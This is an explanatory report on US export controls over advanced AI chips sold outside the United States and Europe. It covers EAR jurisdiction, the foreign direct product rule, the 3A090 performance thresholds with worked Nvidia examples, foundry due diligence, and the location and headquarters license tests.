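# Legal limits on who can buy AI chips outside the United States and Europe

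## How United States law reaches chip sales abroad

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to buyers in much of the world, including sales between two foreign companies. For example, a company in Malaysia that wants a few thousand Nvidia chips for a new data center will probably order servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the goods may never enter the United States. As of December 2026, the seller still needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, unless the buyer belongs to a group headquartered in the United States. The same order from a German company would ordinarily not require a license.

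AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. These multiplications make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used accelerators. AMD is its main American rival, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centers. All four rely on a foundry, a company that makes chips to order, to manufacture their designs. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other firms, mostly in Asia, package and test the chips and build them into servers.

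The United States claims jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. Engineers lay out the chips with software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and the foundries use machines from three other American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

### From the statute to the shipment

The legal basis for US controls on chip exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defense authorization act. Section 1753 of the act authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction (BIS, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Under this authority, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods,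 software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS does not always write the rules it issues. It credited the text of its latest rule, announced in November 2026, to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

The Act also lets BIS act quickly, because Section 1762 exempts its rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date. The July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates took effect the day it went on public display. Some commenters on the first AI chip rule, of October 2022, wanted more notice, but BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile manufacturing equipment. Another commenter thought the rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could follow it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. The risk of stockpiling is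 a good reason to impose a new restriction without notice, but a weaker one when a rule loosens controls. In either case, a buyer planning a data center two years ahead faces uncertainty about the rules.

An export, a reexport or an in-country transfer can require a license. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a server that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia counts as a reexport even if it has never been in the United States. If it passes through Singapore on the way, BIS still regards Malaysia as the destination. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if nothing moves. A Malaysian company makes one if it sells 500 servers to another firm in Malaysia, and it may also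 make one if it keeps the servers but puts them to a different use.

A company that complies with the EAR must also obey the laws of the country it operates in, and obeying those laws does not protect it from BIS enforcement if it violates the EAR.

### A chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to items under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which it calls "subject to the EAR". These include all items physically in the United States and all US-origin items, wherever they are. A chip made in Taiwan that never enters the United States fits neither category, but BIS can regulate it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some foreign-made items because of the technology used to make them.

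The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for sixty years the government applied it mainly to military goods and satellites. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In October 2022 BIS added a version for AI chips, in section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That version has a product test and a destination test.

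To meet the product test, an item must appear on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of sensitive goods, as an advanced computing item. That chiefly means entry 3A090 for chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. The item must also descend from American technology, by either of two routes:

- It is the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of some two dozen listed entries.
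- It comes from a plant outside the United States, and that plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine of American design can therefore bring a chip under US law, even if the machine's maker built it in a third country. Nvidia's chips use American technology in both design and manufacturing, but manufacturing alone would suffice, so a chip designed entirely outside the United States can fall under US law if a foundry makes it with American tools.

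The destination test now excludes almost no sales, because it requires only that the seller know the item is going to "any location worldwide". The version in force in November 2024, set out in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, was limited to certain groups of countries and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It did not cover a Taiwanese-made server sold to a Brazilian company with a Brazilian parent. The worldwide wording arrived with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has since rescinded. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the rescission, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope when it removed most of the rest.

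A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. An accelerator made in Taiwan and shipped to Germany, for example, is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no license. Because BIS already has jurisdiction over such chips worldwide, it can add a country to the license requirement, as it did with Malaysia and Brazil in November 2026, without first extending its authority over the goods.

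A buyer far down the supply chain cannot tell which machines a foundry used. BIS therefore offers a model certificate, in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence on its own. BIS can also notify a company that particular foreign-made items fall under the rule. It may do so orally if written notice follows within two working days.

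A state's right to regulate a sale between companies in two other states is disputed in international law. The usual American justification is the protective principle, which allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security. The advanced computing rule is among the easier rules to defend on this ground because it covers only products that BIS has identified as sensitive in themselves. Some of the foreign direct product rules for companies on the Entity List are not limited to such products and can cover ordinary consumer goods. The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses.

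### American parts in foreign products

A foreign product can also come under the EAR if its controlled US content exceeds the limit set by the de minimis rule. Controlled content means, roughly, US-origin parts that would themselves need a license for the destination. The limit is 25% of the product's value for most countries and 10% for the few in Country Group E, which covers state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba.

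Suppose a Japanese manufacturer sells a machine for $1 million, and controlled American parts account for $180,000, or 18%, of that price. Those parts bring the machine under the EAR if it is going to Iran, but not if it is going to Malaysia. The manufacturer has to calculate this share itself and keep a record of its method.

The de minimis allowance does little to exempt AI servers from US jurisdiction. Jurisdiction can rest on either a product's content or the technology behind it, so a server with very few US-origin parts can still be a foreign direct product. BIS allows no de minimis exemption for some goods. It took that approach in its November 2026 control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster read the rule to mean that a reexporter who knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the allowance.

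### Countries, permissions and parties

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on five kinds of facts about the transaction that BIS lists: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain the countries it treats most favorably. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for some relaxations of the rules. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, including national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5. Because the groups overlap, with Israel and Taiwan each in both A and D, many chip rules apply to a D group "excluding" countries that are also in A:5 or A:6.

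Most of Europe is in one of the favored groups, A:5 or A:6, including all 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland. But the EAR does not treat Europe as a category, and some European countries are in neither group. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro and North Macedonia are not in Group A. Serbia is in Group A only as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an arrangement among countries that export nuclear technology. Ukraine belongs to several such arrangements, but BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) listed it in neither A:5 nor A:6, and its position has not changed. Moldova is in Group D, and Russia and Belarus are in every part of Group D, including the arms embargo list. Being outside A:5 and A:6 does not by itself create a license requirement for AI chips, but it removes a protection that would matter if BIS placed the country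 in D:1 or D:4.

A sale can be lawful in three ways. The first is that no license is required for that item, destination and buyer. The second is that a license is required but the sale qualifies for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without applying if the seller meets stated conditions. The third is that the seller obtains a license, which in the EAR means an authorization that BIS has issued for the transaction. People in the trade often call the first two "license-free", but a seller using an exception must still meet its conditions and usually complete paperwork.

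The EAR also distinguishes between the parties to a sale. If the Malaysian company uses a freight forwarder, the forwarder is an intermediate consignee, an agent who helps to deliver the goods. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives them, and the end user is the party that uses them. These may be one company or several, which matters because some permissions apply only if the ultimate consignee and every end user qualify. A customer who rents the chips over a network does not take delivery of them. BIS dealt with such customers in a separate rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

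Much depends on what the seller knows. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and it infers that awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A reseller who suspects that a customer is buying for someone in China, and avoids asking, may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. The standard is demanding on paper, but a seller's state of mind is hard to prove when the seller, the buyer and the records are all abroad.

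### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. In October 2023 it extended them to many more countries and to companies anywhere with Chinese parents. In January 2025 it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It opened some sales to China to case-by-case review in January 2026 and issued further guidance in May on where it was enforcing the license requirement. In July 2026 it gave the government and approved companies of the United Arab Emirates license-free access. In November 2026 it extended the controls to rented computing power, added five countries to the license requirement and formally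 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

For the eighteen months between the May 2025 announcement and the rescission, the printed regulations required a license for the top tier of AI chips everywhere in the world. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that it enforced this requirement only for certain country groups and for companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A buyer in Kenya or Chile who read only the regulations would have concluded that the sale needed a license. The November 2026 rule removed most of the difference between the regulations and their enforcement. The rule uses "SI" where earlier BIS rules used "AI", because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

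## Which chips are covered

The Malaysian company's order needs a license only if the chips are advanced computing items. For most chips, that depends on total processing performance (TPP), which measures speed, and performance density, which measures speed per square millimeter of silicon. BIS has used both since October 2023, in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. A buyer can calculate them from the maker's datasheet and the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.

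### Speed and density

Entry 3A090 measures speed in multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It defines TPP as follows.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

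A chip that handles several bit lengths has a TPP for each, and the highest one counts. TPP must also be based on the chip's "dense" rate. Makers often advertise a "sparse" rate, usually twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the calculation.

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which foundries have used since roughly the 16-nanometer generation. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

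A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These limits are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and BIS mentioned no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 rule. The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling a powerful system from many small chips that are each under the speed limit. BIS treats .b chips more leniently than .a chips. A seller may be able to ship a .b data center chip under one of two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) or Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).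 NAC requires the seller to notify BIS before shipping to China.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, which gives the same answer. That is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the H100 is a 3A090.a item whatever its density. (With a die of 814 square millimeters, its density is about 19.4, also far above the limit.)

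The H20 is a slower relative that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule. It does about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. The die is again about 814 square millimeters, and 2,370 ÷ 814 gives a performance density of 2.9. Against the table:

- 2,370 is below 4,800, so the chip misses the first row.
- 2,370 is above 1,600, but 2.9 is below 5.92, so it misses the second.
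- 2,370 is below 2,400, so it misses the third, by little more than 1%.
- 2,370 is above 1,600, but 2.9 is below 3.2, so it misses the fourth.

The H20 in the last row falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b because its die is large. At the same speed, it would have been a 3A090.b item on a die of between about 400 and 740 square millimeters, and a 3A090.a item on a smaller die. Nvidia kept the H100's full die area and switched off much of its computing capacity.

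The H20 was therefore outside 3A090 altogether, but in April 2025 BIS informed Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, to other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with parent companies in any of them. The EAR allows BIS to impose a license requirement on a particular company without changing the control list.

### Chips on sale now

Nvidia's and AMD's current data center chips far exceed the limits. For each chip, the table lists the dense rate that produces the highest TPP, based on the makers' specifications. The H20 is included for comparison.

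| Chip | Dense rate (trillion operations a second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,370 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,900 |
| AMD MI355X | 10,066 at 6 bits | 60,400 |
| AMD MI455X | 40,000 at 4 bits | 160,000 |

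The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia improved only the memory. The choice of bit length can greatly affect TPP. The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 only because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, and it is no faster at 8 bits. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when running trained models, which would give it a TPP of 200,000 if BIS accepted that rate as dense.

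All of these except the H20 are 3A090.a items, and the entry has no higher tier for the fastest of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security does distinguish among them when it reviews license applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a looser review for some sales to China, and the H200 and the MI325X are slow enough to qualify.

### Servers and memory

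Few buyers order bare chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain a 3A090.a or 3A090.b chip, but many servers are classified under a different entry because of another feature, most often encryption. The 2022 rule covered these servers with a catch-all for any item on the control list that met the same performance limits. In 2023 BIS replaced the catch-all with a ".z" paragraph in each of nine entries, so that the seller of a server with encryption can see in the encryption entry, at 5A002.z, that the AI chip controls apply.

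In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on sales to companies with Chinese parents. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covers both .a items and .z items containing such chips.

The limits apply to each chip. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of nearly 19,000, more than an H100's, but it is not a 4A090 item because none of its chips meets the limits. BIS adds up TPP across a whole installation only in its rule on rented computing power, where the threshold is 12,000,000.

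A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed data to an AI chip much faster than ordinary memory can. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimeter of the stack or package. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

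The memory control, 3A090.c, is narrower than the rest of the entry. It requires a license only for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and it does not apply to memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. It therefore does not cover the HBM inside a finished H20, but it does stop a Chinese manufacturer from buying loose HBM stacks to put beside its own processor. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 control on data centers leaves out 3A090.c. The reason is probably that data centers have no use for loose stacks.

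### Gaming cards

Modern gaming graphics cards use the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, and many have specifications that reach the control thresholds. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3,600 on a die of 378 square millimeters, for a performance density of 9.5. A data center chip with those figures would fall under 3A090.a.

A note to entry 3A090 exempts a chip from paragraphs .a and .b if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed" for data centers. The exemption also covers any computer that contains the chip. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 5090 at about 6,700, remains a 3A090.a item, but the seller may be able to use license exception NAC or ACA.

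BIS said in 2023 that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, and requiring a license for every high-end gaming computer would have interfered with a lot of it. Technical differences also support the exemption, since gaming cards have less memory than data center chips and lack the fast links that let thousands of accelerators work on one model. But the phrase "designed or marketed" covers only the seller's plans, even though the buyer decides where to install the card. Nvidia has sold the same die design in the GeForce RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a data center product. The 4,800 ceiling limits how much anyone can gain from a chip being labeled as a gaming product.

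Gaming cards are getting faster, though, and the ceiling has not changed. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, exceeds it by about 10%, and the RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025, by 40%.

### Designing to the limit

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that publishing a number lets chip companies design chips that stay under it. Companies have done this since 2022.

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, applied to chips with both a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured much like TPP, and a data transfer rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with about 5,000 and exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut the transfer rate to 400. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, cutting the transfer rate from 900 to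 400. Nvidia could sell both modified chips to China without a license for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that it had learned that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the link speed condition, which brought both chips under control, and added the density test. Nvidia then designed another set of products:

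| Chip | Intended use | Relevant figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | data center | TPP 2,370 | 2,400 |
| L20 | data center | density 3.14 | 3.2 |
| L2 | data center | TPP 1,540 | 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D | gaming | TPP 4,710 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D | gaming | TPP 4,750 | 4,800 |

All five are within 4% of a limit, which can hardly be a coincidence.

The second rule limited AI training far more effectively than the first, even though Nvidia designed chips to the limit both times. The A800, designed for the first rule, had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same arithmetic performance, so Chinese buyers lost very little. The H20, designed for the second, had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. A company training a model would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

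The second rule fell short on memory, which TPP does not measure. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the original H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 can outperform the H100 at some of this work. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the April 2025 letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

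A letter of this kind is hard to design around because companies don't know the rule until the letter arrives. That lack of notice is also a flaw. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments, even though the chip had complied with every published limit. The letter also bound only Nvidia, so BIS had to write separately to AMD about a comparable chip, the MI308. Published thresholds encourage designers to build chips like the H20, but they let buyers and designers know the law in advance. To keep that advantage, BIS will probably have to add memory bandwidth to the formula and accept that designers will build to that limit as well.

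### When the foundry cannot tell

All these calculations require knowing how fast the chip is. Nvidia knows this for its own products, but a foundry making a chip for an unfamiliar customer may have to rely on what the customer tells it.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to think there was a serious gap in the controls, because a foundry may not be able to tell whether a chip it makes exceeds the 3A090 limits. BIS explained in January 2025 that a customer can misstate a chip's performance, that the contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and that performance is hard to judge even with the file. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company combine several of them in one package. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that smaller chips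 could also exceed the limits. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a die matching one it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. When one of them exports a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item for data centers and meet every license requirement for such items, unless it can rebut the presumption. The presumption applies only to these companies, so a distributor further down the supply chain classifies the chip in the ordinary way.

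One of the three exceptions the rule offered depends on the chip's designer. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the designer, the foundry may accept its datasheet. The foundry may also accept the datasheet of an "authorized" designer, which must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain favored countries, have no base or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to provide information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Authorized status was to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer must have applied for approval to be authorized, and its authorized status lapses 180 days after it applies.

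The other two rely on counting transistors. In one, the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed destinations. In the other, a packaging company on a BIS list does so. In both cases, the packager attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though the 2025 text gives no figure for 2028. The simplest way to estimate the count is to multiply the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million, so a 250-square-millimeter die has at most about 23 billion and is under the limit, but a package with two of these dies has about 46 billion and exceeds it.

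In November 2026 BIS stopped designers in countries where AI chips need a license from using the transistor routes. The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from foundries in Taiwan or South Korea. Small design firms without approved status had used these routes the most. Authorized status is not open to Malaysian companies, so a Malaysian start-up now has to get BIS approval as a designer, or its foundry has to get a license.

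The rule affected Chinese chip designers immediately. TSMC ordered a halt to their affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless they obtained a US license, two people told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC's guidance generally limits these designers to 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

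The rule also affects chips that have nothing to do with data centers. The 16-nanometer process is about a decade old, and Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the new rule threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A phone processor with 10 billion transistors would have passed the old test easily. If its designer is Chinese, the foundry must now treat it as a data center AI chip, even if its actual TPP is far below 1,600. When the transistor routes were still open to these designers, BIS expected the 2025 version of the presumption to generate 375 extra license applications a year.

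## Which buyers need a license: location and headquarters

When a chip is above the performance limits, whether the sale needs a license usually depends on where the chips are going and where the buyer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters. Either is enough to require a license. The Malaysian company needs one because its data center is in Malaysia. A Chinese company would need one for a data center in Malaysia, Japan or Germany because its headquarters is in China.

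### The location test

A sale of advanced computing items needs a license if the destination is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. Under the BIS country list in force in August 2026, this destination rule covers about 45 countries and territories, including China, Russia, most of the Middle East, the Caucasus, Central Asia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. It does not cover most of Africa and Latin America.

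BIS uses these groups for many kinds of goods, and it placed most of the countries in them for reasons unrelated to AI. D:1, the national security group, still largely reflects Cold War divisions and includes Vietnam, Laos, Mongolia and most of the former Soviet republics. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:4, which concerns missile technology. D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes, and the State Department's list prevails if the two differ.

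The table covers some important buyers. "No" means only that the buyer's location does not require a license. The buyer may still need one because of where it is headquartered or because it is named on a list.

| Destination | Relevant groups | License needed because of location? |
|---|---|---|
| India | A:5 | No |
| Japan | A:5 | No |
| South Korea | A:5 | No |
| Taiwan | A:6, D:3 | No |
| Israel | A:6, D:2, D:3, D:4 | No |
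| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Qatar | D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | D:1, D:3 | Yes |

Israel is the only country in the table that needs the exclusion for A:5 and A:6. Without it, Israel would be treated like Saudi Arabia because it is in D:4. Taiwan does not need the exclusion, because its only D group is D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons and is not used in the chip rules. BIS lists the United Arab Emirates in Group A and in no D group, but limits one license exception there to buyers it has approved.

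A government can ask the United States to change its country group. In June 2026, Vietnam asked to be removed from D:1 and D:3, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026). Only the D:1 request matters for AI chips. If the United States granted it, the location test would no longer apply to a data center in Hanoi, unless the Commerce Department later named Vietnam individually, as it now can.

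### Five countries added by name

Since November 19, 2026, a license has also been required for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is in a D group, and Singapore is in A:6, which would normally keep it out of the chip controls. BIS named the countries in the license requirement itself instead of changing their groups, so Singapore keeps the benefits of A:6 for other goods.

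The stated reason is diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer, place or use that their authorization did not allow. BIS describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. A higher-than-normal risk can still be low enough that most sales are harmless, which would justify closer checks on particular buyers. An unacceptable risk better justifies requiring every non-American buyer in the country to apply for a license.

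The requirement covers sales within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian company that bought servers in early 2026, when BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Malaysia, can keep using them but now needs a license to sell them to another Malaysian company. This will probably lower the servers' resale value, because American groups are the main local customers who can still buy them without a license. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions, for servers already on their way when the rule took effect.

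BIS made an exception for American companies. Chips can go to the five countries without a license if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and certain reports are made. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must make those reports, not the buyer. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer that ships servers to an American cloud company in Malaysia has to report the sale, even though the factory and the data center are both outside the United States.

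The risk of diversion only partly explains this exception. An American parent has executives and assets within reach of American courts, so BIS can punish it more easily if the chips disappear. But a Japanese or French cloud company is not obviously more likely than an American one to pass chips to a Chinese buyer, and it now needs a license in Malaysia that its American competitor does not. Its home country's standing does not help it, because the location test depends on where the chips go. Whether or not BIS intended it, the exception gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, where they can build without waiting for a license while everyone else has to apply.

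The exception also applies only in those five countries. An American company that wants to put the same servers in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam must apply for a license, like any other buyer there.

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, neither of whom has a veto. This power lets Commerce respond when smugglers move to countries that are not on the list. If Malaysian intermediaries set up again in the Philippines, which is in no D group, Commerce can add the Philippines without first arguing that it belongs among countries that raise missile or national security concerns.

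BIS also intends to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences it lists include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Governments in the region may worry more about import restrictions than about the chip rules, since the restrictions could affect industries that have never bought an accelerator. For a buyer planning a data center in a country where the location test doesn't currently apply, the test may apply by the time the chips are delivered. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, but the requirement applies in the meantime.

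### The headquarters test

The first AI chip rule, issued in October 2022, required a license to ship restricted chips to China, but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS extended the requirement to such subsidiaries in one of two rules it announced a year later. Both took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Covington's *US expands October 7, 2022 export controls restrictions* (2023).

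The headquarters test requires a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever the buyer operates. The rules name Macau separately because it is not in D:5. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China but lists Macau on its own, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls to Macau only in January 2023.

The test covers the whole ownership chain. If a company in Shenzhen owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a company in Dublin, which owns a data center operator in Oslo, the operator needs a license to receive accelerators in Norway, although a Norwegian-owned operator ordinarily would not.

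China is the main target, but the test applies to all of the more than twenty countries in D:5. They include Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are under arms embargoes because of armed conflict or political repression and have little or no AI industry. A Zimbabwean mining group that wanted a rack of accelerators for its London office would need a license because, like Alibaba, it is headquartered in a D:5 country. When the State Department adds a country to its embargo list, the chip rules therefore also apply to that country's companies wherever they operate.

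The test covers all destinations outside the United States, but a sale within the country is not an export. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can therefore buy chips for use in the United States without an export license, although it would need one to send them to its affiliate in Canada.

A harder problem is that the test depends on where companies are headquartered, not on who owns their shares. A company headquartered in Singapore and owned by three Chinese citizens does not count as Chinese, because it has no parent company. The same is true of a company with a Chinese investor who holds 20%. Moving a company's head office from Beijing to Singapore may take it outside the test, if the move is real and no Chinese parent remains.

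Headquarters make a practical test because they are usually easy to find, while shareholdings change daily and may be hidden behind nominees. A test that counted every Chinese shareholder would also catch many companies listed on the New York and London stock exchanges. But a headquarters test encourages companies to restructure to avoid it. BIS seems aware of this, since in the November 2026 rule it tells chip exporters, foundries and data centers to look into "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 or Macau when they check customers under the new control on rented computing power. A Chinese shareholder may therefore give a seller reason to ask more questions even where it does not create a license requirement.

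### The doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

For about a year, sellers were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips, because BIS had moved the requirement for those chips to a different section of the EAR. The 2023 rule had put the test in section 744.23, as a control on particular end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for 3A090.a chips worldwide, which made a separate test for Chinese subsidiaries unnecessary. BIS therefore made the requirement for those chips part of the worldwide one in section 742.6. It left the requirement for the slower 3A090.b chips where it was.

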